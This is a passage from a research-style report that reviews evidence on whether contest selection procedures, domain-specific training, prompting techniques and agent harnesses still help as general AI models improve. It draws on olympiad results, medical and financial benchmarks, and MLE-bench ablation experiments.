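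Two results in the table are relevant to o3. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to OpenAI's rule for o3, did worse than choosing at random. The rule may have suited o3 better, but it could also have lowered o3's score. Clustering alone barely helped. Most of the gain came from the tournament, in which the model judges the candidates, so this part of the fix should improve as models do. The tournament also takes a lot of computation. Judging the candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens (fragments of text), about as many as writing them.

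### Contests since then

OpenAI moved away from hand-built selection. For the 2025 olympiad, it entered an ensemble of general models and trained none specially for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. Another model and a basic heuristic chose which solutions to submit. The system scored 533.29, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI's Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might outperform any scaffold the team could build.

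About a month later, OpenAI went further at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that its system chose its own answers with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The system's first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. The best human team solved 11. Even a perfect selection procedure could add little when the first answer is nearly always right, so this result comes closer than o3's to showing that such a procedure is redundant.

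Developers with weaker models continued to use procedures for choosing which programs to submit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a general model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, that scored 492 points on the 2025 olympiad "without targeted training", but DeepSeek still sampled 500 programs per problem, filtered them and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. Two small Nvidia models wrote, selected and submitted programs in repeated rounds, with the judge's verdicts fed back each time. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 343.37 overall, a silver-level result, but on one problem it scored 90.37 against 75.29 for OpenAI's system. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a later model scored 439.28, a gold-level result.

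Nvidia has also run something closer to a controlled test. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) applied specialised training and a feedback procedure to a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, and a much larger one, Nemotron-3-Ultra. The models learned mainly by imitating solutions written by a stronger general model. With one attempt at each problem, Nano rose from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points on the 2025 olympiad, while Ultra rose only from 45.5% to 50.7%. Training thus recovered about a third of the points Nano had been missing, but less than a tenth of Ultra's.

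This may reflect differences in training rather than a specialised fix becoming less useful as models improve. Ultra was trained with one pass through about 478,000 examples, while Nano had three passes through 1.2 million, plus reinforcement learning. Ultra's teacher was also only moderately better than Ultra, at 55.3%. When the team switched to GLM-5.2, a general model that scored 66.0%, Ultra reached 59.4% and recovered about a quarter of its missing points. The value of this training seems to depend largely on how much better the teacher is than the student. Neither specialist matched GLM-5.2 on single attempts, so an engineer who could afford to run GLM-5.2 would have had no reason to prefer them for single attempts.

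With the feedback procedure, by contrast, the stronger model, Ultra, gained more. In each of five rounds, the model writes 200 programs, and software submits ten that differ from one another. Before the next round, the model sees the judge's score for each subtask and some earlier programs. Nano improved from 360.6 points after the first round to 468.2 after the fifth, while Ultra improved from 343.9 to 502.0. Some of the increase comes from making more submissions, but both models made the same number.

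This makes sense if the procedure supplies information instead of making up for poor reasoning. No model has access to the hidden tests, and a capable model can make better use of a partial score. On the ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passed every test, Ultra improved only from 9.0 to 9.6 problems out of 12.

Nvidia used a version of this system live during the 2026 olympiad and scored 535.4, above the best human's 498.27. For the final round, the team brought back much of the o1-ioi method, including generated test inputs, validity checks and a ranking of 1,000 programs. In five later runs, the standard feedback procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The added steps may have helped a little, but one live score within that range isn't enough to show that they did.

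Brown's forecast has therefore held up better for OpenAI's models than for the field. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) still reports contest scores for a new model that were obtained by generating 200 programs per round and submitting up to ten, selected because they compiled, passed the sample tests and differed from one another.

### Olympiad mathematics

Mathematics went through a similar change between 2024 and 2026. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic geometry program. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than students get. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

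A year later OpenAI entered an experimental general model that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs. It worked without tools, in the same two four-and-a-half-hour sessions as the students, and solved five of the six problems. Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who attributes the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, not to "narrow, task-specific methodology". Outsiders could not check that description, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes criticism of how little the company had disclosed about the model.

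Google DeepMind also scored 35 points in 2025, with a version of its general Gemini model. The company said it had included a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems in the training, and general hints for olympiad questions in the model's instructions. It no longer used the formal language or the separate geometry program, but it still did some targeted work on the training and the prompt.

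Extra procedures still mattered a great deal for other models. DeepSeek's Speciale reached 35 points on the same problems by repeatedly writing a proof, checking it and revising it, a loop that the company took from its specialised mathematics model. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that its 30-billion-parameter model scored 21 points when it answered directly and 35 with additional search and self-correction, recovering two thirds of the missing points. The same methods raised the model's score on the 2026 US olympiad from 15 to 35.

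In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn a perfect score at the IMO, as Chen reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score. It is unclear how much olympiad-specific work went into either system, so neither result alone shows that an ordinary general model can do this. There is some informal evidence that one can. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) describes a test in which the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42.

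Nvidia's purpose-trained system officially scored 30 that year, one point above the gold cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). It ran several searches at once and used a model to verify proofs during the process. It produced a new solution to Problem 6 only after 8 hours and 25 minutes, well after the session had ended. The specialised system scored lower than more general models, but Nvidia was publishing a recipe that others could reproduce, and nobody matched the systems for size or computation. The olympiad is also no longer a useful test of fixes for the best models, because a model that scores 42 cannot score any higher.

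### Research proofs

AI systems still have plenty of room to improve on research problems, and the set-ups used for these problems vary much more. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes some results that systems proposed, proved and verified with hardly any human involvement, and others that came out of long conversations with general chatbots.

Tsoukalas and colleagues built a specialised agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. It solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 other open conjectures, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). These were roughly 2.5% and 9% of the problems it attempted. Language models can write a convincing proof that contains a mistake, and Lean's formal checks protect against this.

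General models needed less elaborate help in other cases, but they rarely worked from the problem statement alone. After ChatGPT proved a conjecture that had stood for 50 years, OpenAI released the prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to make the model put in the necessary effort. When an unreleased version of Claude made an advance on the distribution of prime numbers in August 2026, Anthropic had 60 copies of it explore approaches and check the work. TechSpot reports that the humans involved mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

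Much larger results soon followed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes how an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven with a million-dollar prize. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

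A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge began the search in an easier setting, then steered it towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says a key suggestion near the end came from Claude (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

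These proofs are far beyond what the specialised systems of 2024 could do, so general models have clearly overtaken those systems. The proofs are weaker evidence on whether the remaining help is redundant, because nobody has published runs of the same models on the same problems without the prompt, the team of copies or the mathematician. Lean's role also changed. AlphaProof needed Lean to find proofs at all. When a proof is 17 million lines long, other people also need Lean to trust the result, and a more capable model doesn't remove that need.

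### Finance and medicine

In contests and mathematics, the specialised systems were mostly procedures built around a model. Companies in finance and medicine have more often trained the model itself on documents from their field.

In *BloombergGPT* (2023), Wu, Irsoy and colleagues trained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial documents. GPT-4 was trained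 with far more computation, so the comparison supports the weak claim but doesn't show that financial training was useless. A version of GPT-4 trained on Bloomberg's archive might have done better still.

More recent financial models usually start from a general model. *Fin-R1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 60,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's average over five financial benchmarks from 65.6 to 75.2, compared with 78.2 for DeepSeek-R1. It scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on two benchmarks of financial calculation (76 to 71 and 85 to 82) and lower on the other three, including one where it scored below the model it started from. Specialised training mainly provided most of a large model's performance at a fraction of the running cost.

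In medicine, researchers have tested whether specialisation is redundant by comparing specialised models directly with the general models they were built from, which is the right test. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with the best prompt chosen separately for each model. On medical questions with a few worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did significantly worse in 38.2%. The general models had probably already been trained on much of the same medical literature. Earlier studies had often reported larger benefits, partly because they gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one.

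But medical training can still help a smaller model. In Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter medical model scored 87.7% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The general model it was built from scored 74.9%, so the training removed about half the wrong answers. The medical model's training data included exam questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. DeepSeek-R1, which had no medical specialisation, still scored nearly three points higher than the medical model, though Google estimated that it cost about ten times as much to run. General models have also reached high scores on such exams, at first with special prompting methods and later without them.

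Exam scores are a narrow measure of usefulness to doctors, so *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) combined exam questions with HealthBench, which grades answers to realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians. It compared two products sold to clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three general models scored higher than the clinical products on the 1,000 items, and GPT-5 scored highest. The clinical products draw on selected medical literature, which may make their answers easier to verify and keep up to date, but the scores reflected little of this. Because the study compared finished products, it can't show whether the same literature would improve GPT-5's answers.

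### Protein structure and weather

Specialised models keep a much clearer lead where the task has little to do with text. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures that biologists have determined by experiment. It also uses related sequences from other species, because positions that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded protein. Predicting human writing gives a language model little practice at turning this kind of evidence into coordinates for thousands of atoms.

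In this field, more general learning has replaced some hand-built parts. The 2021 version of AlphaFold contained a module that positioned the protein's pieces using geometry its designers had worked out. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement, a more generic network that generates atom positions directly. The new version also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its designers built in less knowledge about proteins, but the model still specialises in molecular structure.

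The related sequences have been harder to do without. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on protein sequences instead of human text and used it to predict structures without looking up related sequences. Their system, ESMFold, was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on a set of difficult test proteins, averaging 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. The large model had learned part of what the lookup provides, but not all of it.

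Weather forecasting also has its own data and objective, and it requires so much output that a general model would be expensive to use. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained a model called GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this 40 times for a ten-day forecast. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecasting system, a physics simulation run on a supercomputer, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

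Each state GraphCast predicts has 227 values at about a million points around the globe, so one ten-day forecast contains more than nine billion numbers. A language model that wrote them out one at a time would need more tokens than GenCluster used to write all its candidate programs for an entire olympiad. GraphCast has only about 37 million parameters and produces the forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. A general model can still help a forecaster by running GraphCast and explaining the result, but the forecast then comes from the specialised system.

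Broader training does help within weather forecasting. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, trained one model, Aurora, on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data. Aurora outperformed operational systems at predicting air quality, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather, but it still needed separate fine-tuning for each task.

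## Experiments on prompting techniques as models improve

Prompting techniques are among the easiest fixes to test the strong claim with, because researchers can copy a prompt in seconds and run older and newer models with and without it.

### The techniques and the weaknesses behind them

Most of these experiments concern three techniques:

- Worked examples, or few-shot prompting: a prompt for sorting customer reviews begins with three reviews already marked "positive" or "negative".
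- Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought: the user adds "Let's think step by step" to a maths problem.
- Constraint prompts: the user sets rules for the answer, such as "use only the numbers given in the problem".

Worked examples became popular with GPT-3. They show a model what kind of answer the user wants and, in programming, how to format a solution, as *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) explains. Step-by-step prompting was a response to poor results on simple maths word problems, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Early models tended to give an answer without any working. At first, users wrote out the reasoning in a few examples for each new kind of task. Researchers then found that a single generic sentence asking the model to reason step by step also helped, though often less. Constraint prompts are meant to stop a model from adding assumptions that the question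 doesn't contain.

In 2022, step-by-step prompting helped only large models, those with about 100 billion parameters, and it lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion. Smaller models benefited later, partly because developers trained them on written reasoning.

### A prompt that stopped helping

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a constraint prompt called Sculpting. It tells the model that it is a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", forbids outside knowledge and common sense, and requires the model to show every calculation and label its final answer. Khan compared Sculpting with the bare question and with an ordinary step-by-step prompt on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems:

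| Model | Problems | Question alone | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The Sculpting prompt removed half of GPT-4o-mini's failures and three quarters of GPT-4o's, but none of GPT-5's. It was redundant for GPT-5 even though there were still errors to fix, with 79 problems wrong on the full benchmark.

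Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion," in which rules that prevent errors in a weaker model cause them in a stronger one. In one problem, a party host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the missing guests twice. Sculpting prevented this by holding the model to the stated figure. But the same rules led GPT-5 to misread "two times older" as three times as old, a mistake it didn't make without them.

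Sculpting did worse on GPT-5 only in comparison with the step-by-step prompt, and did exactly as well as no prompt at all. Sculpting also asks for step-by-step working, so its prohibitions may have cancelled out a benefit that GPT-5 would otherwise have had. The evidence for Sculpting's earlier advantage is thin, because it beat step-by-step prompting on GPT-4o by only four problems. Its 31-problem deficit on GPT-5 is less likely to be due to chance. Khan acknowledges that the study covers only one set of maths word problems and one company's models.

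The step-by-step column gives less support to the strong claim. The gain fell from 5 points on GPT-4o to 2.4 on GPT-5, but the prompt removed about 40% of the failures in both cases. By that measure it worked as well on GPT-5, which had fewer failures to remove. However, the prompt also asked for a clearly stated final answer. Replies to the bare question often didn't label one, and when they didn't, Khan's scoring software took the last number it found. Some of GPT-5's gain may therefore come from answers being easier to score.

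### Models that reason without being asked

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested step-by-step prompting more broadly in 2025, asking each question 25 times. They concluded that the technique helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and makes a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. Written reasoning also takes computation, so asking for it can slow a model down for little benefit.

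A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. On eight models that had not been set to reason, five ways of asking for reasoning raised the average score from 48.3% by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant difference among the five. On four models with built-in reasoning switched on, none of the five improved on the average of 70.8%. Those models still got 29% of the questions wrong, so they had room to improve, and the lack of any gain is good evidence that built-in reasoning makes these prompts redundant.

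The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not fully explain the contrast. But Preet and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off within the same model, using a plain prompt. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 rose from 61.2% to 73.9%, a much larger gain than any prompt produced in the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1 points.

All such comparisons need a score for the model without step-by-step reasoning, which is surprisingly hard to get. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer. To prevent this, they also began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens.

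The researchers ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on 398 competition maths problems with its built-in reasoning mode off. Step-by-step prompting scored 2.7 points higher than asking the model for only the answer, and 16.0 points higher than forcing it to give only the answer. When asked but not forced, the model still wrote a longer reply to 79% of the problems.

An engineer who adds the step-by-step request to an answer-only prompt gains the 2.7 points. The 16 points are closer to the benefit of the reasoning itself, although cutting off a reply can disturb a model in other ways. Ariel and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with forced answers across 29 open-weight models and found that more accurate models gained more from the reasoning. So step-by-step reasoning still helps, but asking for it helps much less than it used to because models increasingly reason that way without being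 asked.

Models mostly absorbed these prompting techniques through training, not as a by-product of scale. Developers rewarded models for reasoning before they answered, or trained them on text that contained worked solutions. This training was still much more general than the prompts it replaced, since it taught one habit that helps with many kinds of task.

OpenAI advised users of o1 against asking the model to reason step by step. However, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) notes that the official guidelines for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two other reasoning models, recommend adding "Please reason step by step" to maths questions.

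### Medical prompting from GPT-4 to o1

An early example of the change comes from medicine, where Microsoft researchers could see the effect of each part of an elaborate prompt. Their 2023 method, Medprompt, added solved exam questions similar to the new one to the prompt, with step-by-step explanations that GPT-4 had written. It then ran the model several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and took a majority vote.

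GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% on the medical exam questions in MedQA with Medprompt, compared with 81.4% with a prompt containing five ordinary examples. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 96.0% on the same test with a simple prompt and cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. On a separate set of clinical-knowledge questions, however, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8% and o1-preview scored 93.6%.

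The researchers then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview itself. Adding five worked examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples slightly lowered its average score across all the benchmarks. Voting over several runs still raised the score on every benchmark. The model had already been trained to reason step by step, which Medprompt had used prompting to achieve.

Some MedQA questions are mislabelled or ambiguous, and Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview came close to the highest achievable score. That ceiling might hide a small benefit from worked examples, but it can't explain why worked examples lowered the score. Preet and colleagues later tested models on ten benchmarks, including MedQA, and also found that extra reasoning prompts help little once a model reasons by itself. They gave each model one attempt per question, so they didn't test voting, the part of Medprompt that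 had remained useful.

### Why worked examples can do harm

Part of the problem is that models tend to imitate the examples they are given. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on GSM8K. Human-written examples raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%. The same kind of examples lowered the score of Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, from 83.8% to 74.2% at best. When the examples were Mathstral's own solutions, it scored 83.6%, close to its original score. Mathstral seems to have followed the format of the human examples instead of working in a way that suited it better.

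The prompt "Let's think step by step" did no harm, but it removed 43% of Llama's failures and only 14% of Mathstral's, so the difference isn't explained by how much room each model had to improve. Pushkin and colleagues also had each model restate its final answer as a single number before marking, which avoids the scoring problem in Khan's test. This makes their evidence better than Khan's on this point, but it comes from small models, and the two models differ in more than their training in mathematics.

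Examples that show answers without working can suppress reasoning. Ariel and colleagues put five questions and their bare answers before each GSM8K problem. The share of replies longer than 16 tokens fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and the average score dropped by 5.7 points. When the researchers made the models answer directly both with and without the examples, the examples raised the score by 2.9 points. The examples were still somewhat useful, but they lowered scores overall because they discouraged the models from working through the problem.

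### Telling a strong model how much to write

A model that reasons unprompted can also write too much. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points.

Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models and asked for short answers, such as fewer than 50 words for a maths problem. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell about three points from 84.4%. This cut the gap between them by two thirds. The large models overtook the small ones on two of the five benchmarks, GSM8K and a set of science questions, but these made up only 24 of the problems. On reading comprehension, the gap grew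 slightly.

This is evidence that a prompt can help a strong model more than a weak one, but it doesn't show that asking for brevity is a good general policy. Hakim tested the short-answer prompt only on problems chosen because large models did badly on them. Large models did better than small ones on 48.1% of all the problems, and shorter answers might have lowered their scores on those. An engineer doesn't know in advance which kind of problem a user will send. The large models in the experiment, such as Llama-3.1-405B, are also well behind today's best models.

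Reasoning models may instead benefit from being told to think longer. Nori and colleagues found that o1-preview became more accurate when the prompt told it to take its time. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling newer models to "think hard" because they sometimes answer too quickly. In one of its examples, a model miscounted the references in a document after less than five seconds, then got the number right in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. One success is weak evidence, but the amount of effort a model spends does vary, and the instruction targets it.

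Allowing more reasoning helps less. Preet and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning eightfold and gained between 0.5 and 2.1 points, because the models used at most a fifth of the new limit.

### Information the model cannot know

Some prompts, like the skill that named the map projection in the earthquake task, supply facts instead of a way of thinking. Khojah and colleagues asked models to write functions for real software projects. Step-by-step prompting had no significant effect on whether the code was correct. Worked examples did help significantly, and so did the function's signature, which specifies the arguments the function should accept. The rest of the project relies on those arguments, so a model that guesses them wrong can write otherwise good code that fails the tests.

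Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated part of that study with older and newer models. Averaged over three runs of 195 tasks, four of the six models solved these shares:

| Model | Task alone | With two examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-Large | 40.7% | 45.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
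| GPT-4o | 42.4% | 43.6% | 41.5% |

The examples were pairs of inputs and correct outputs, so they could clarify details that the task description left open. Mistral-Large gained slightly more from them than the much smaller Mistral-7B. Step-by-step prompting helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's score. Both models failed most of the tasks, so both had plenty of room to improve. These results fit the idea that better models need less help with reasoning but just as much information.

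The GPT results fit it less well. The examples raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.2 points, against 4.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though both models had almost the same room to improve. Even so, GPT-4o without examples scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo with them, so the newer model did not make up for leaving them out. The smaller gain may also be noise, since the same kind of examples raised GPT-4o by 4.2 points in the original study, from 47.5% to 51.7%. Rudyk and colleagues could not reproduce scores that high. For the Qwen models, by contrast, examples lowered the older version's score and slightly raised the newer one's.

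A capable model could find a function's arguments by itself if it could open the project's files, but an engineer would have to give it that access.

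## Experiments on the software built around AI agents

Engineers can change a model and its harness independently, so they can measure how much each part of the harness helps and whether it helps stronger models less.

### The weakness behind each part

Most parts of a harness make sense only if the model has a particular weakness:

| Part of the harness | What it does | Weakness it assumes |
|---|---|---|
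| Running code, with retries | Runs the model's program and sends back any error message | The model can only write text |
| Search over candidate solutions | Keeps many attempts and decides which to develop further | The model settles on one idea too early or keeps refining a bad one |
| Memory | Stores notes and summaries outside the context window | The model loses track of a long job |
| Teams of agents | Gives planning, coding and checking to separate agents | One session can't manage the whole job |
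| Checking and selection | Tests results and chooses the final answer | The model misjudges its own work |

The first row is about access. A model that can only return text cannot open a data file, however capable it is. A skilled person with a computer can do everything in the other rows without special software, and a good enough model might too.

### Adding machinery to a plain session

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested these assumptions on machine-learning engineering, in which an agent receives a dataset and must build a program that makes accurate predictions from it. The researchers, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, used tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past competitions on the website Kaggle. It compares an agent's result with the human entries, so an agent can earn a medal and a percentile rank.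 Every run used the same hardware, including a single A100 graphics processor. Except when comparing models, the researchers used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Giving the model direct access to files and commands made the biggest difference. In the chat condition, the model received the task and a summary of the data, replied with a complete program, and got the error message back if the program crashed. In the other condition, it could open files and run commands itself. Each run had six hours to produce one submission. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, a strong model from Moonshot AI, did far better with direct access, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google, also improved. The model could also retry in the chat condition, so retries evidently don't make up for being unable to inspect the data or test code before writing the whole program.

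Next, the team filled 24 hours with a series of such sessions and varied the rule for choosing which earlier solution each new session should build on:

- Chain: the most recent solution.
- Greedy: the solution with the best validation score, which is the agent's own estimate from data it held back from training.
- UCB1: a compromise between solutions that score well and solutions that the harness has hardly developed yet.
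- Best-of-N: none, so every session starts from scratch.

UCB1 gives each solution a priority and picks the highest:

priority = r ÷ (n − 1) + 0.75 × √(ln(n + 1) ÷ (c + 1))

Here *n* is the number of solutions so far and *c* is the number built directly on this one. The rank *r* starts at 0 for the worst solution and is based on the best score that a solution or any of its descendants has reached. Suppose there are four solutions, and the highest-ranked has two direct descendants. Its priority is 1 + 0.55 = 1.55. The second-ranked has none, so its priority is 0.67 + 0.95 = 1.62, and the harness develops that one next.

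Engineers did not trust a model to make judgements such as how to balance old and new ideas. Yet no rule was significantly better than any other across 29 tasks. The largest difference, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, was 2.7 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6).

The researchers then removed the search rule. In this version, called Malena, one session lasts the full 24 hours, and the harness does little more than prompt the model to continue if it stops early. Malena also has tools for registering submissions, running jobs in the background, and checking the hardware and the time left.

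| Method | Percentile of the submission chosen | Percentile of the best submission made | Lost in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain session (Malena) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The plain session won significantly more medals than each of the four search rules, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. But its best submissions were hardly better than those from UCB1 or Best-of-N, so most of its advantage over those two came from choosing better among its submissions. o1-ioi's test-time strategy also lost most of its points at this step. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that a single session chooses better because it tests all its candidates on the same held-back data, while independent sessions each divide the data differently, so their scores aren't comparable.

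Teams of agents did no better than a single plain session. On 14 tasks that were too hard for Gemma but within reach of Kimi K3, the plain session earned a medal in 55.7% of runs. Encouraging the agent to delegate work to helper agents gave 45.2%, and running three sessions in parallel gave 52.4%, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the parallel sessions could also message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%, a significant drop. However, the three sessions had to share one graphics processor, which made teamwork harder.

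Memory mattered less than its prominence in harness design suggests. On ten tasks, the researchers cut the context window from a million tokens to 64,000, which forced the harness to summarise the session 9.5 times on average and discard about three quarters of the text each time. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but with 40 runs in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

Some parts did help. On the 29 tasks, the plain session without the background-jobs tool won medals in 62.1% of runs. When the team also removed the tool that reports the hardware and the time left, the rate fell to 50.6%. Like the function signatures in the prompting experiments, that tool supplies information, which may be why a strong model still benefited from it. Unrequested reminders of the elapsed time lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%.

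The researchers also improved results in the shorter, six-hour sessions by adding a bundle that included the time and hardware reports, helper agents, a search tool for pretrained models and strict rules on validation. The medal rate rose from 36.8% to 41.8%, a significant improvement, though it removed only about 8% of the failures. So the finding that extra machinery adds nothing applies to the long sessions, and even there the plain session depended on a few simple tools.

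### Published harnesses against the plain session

These tests used simplified versions of each part, so Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses as released, apart from bug fixes and settings. MLEvolve grows a tree of candidate programs, each written in a single reply. Arbor has a coordinator that maintains a tree of ideas and sends other agents to try them out. AiScientist is one long conversation with helper agents and two running logs. ScienceFlow runs one or more exploring workers. Each had 24 hours per task on 30 tasks, and the table gives the share of runs that earned a medal:

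| Harness | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain session | 17.8% | 44.4% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Arbor | – | 50.0% | 45.8% | 60.0% |
| AiScientist | 20.0% | 45.6% | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| MLEvolve | 22.2% | 26.7% | 39.2% | 50.0% |
| ScienceFlow | – | 34.4% | 24.4% | – |

With GLM 5.2, the plain session scored 62.5% and the best published harness scored 47.1%. With the other two strong models, Arbor matched the plain session on Kimi K3 and had a small lead on DeepSeek V4 Flash that could be due to chance. No published harness was significantly better than the plain session with any of the three models.

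Gemma, unlike the three stronger models, did better with MLEvolve than in the plain session. Its average percentile was 42.9 with MLEvolve and 32.4 without, a significant difference, although its lead in medals was not significant. The three stronger models scored between 9 and 16 percentile points lower with MLEvolve. This is the pattern we would expect if the strong claim were true. But models in MLEvolve's tree search give single replies and have no direct access to files or a shell, which probably explains some of the stronger models' drop. Gemma's smaller context window may also have lowered its score in a 24-hour session.

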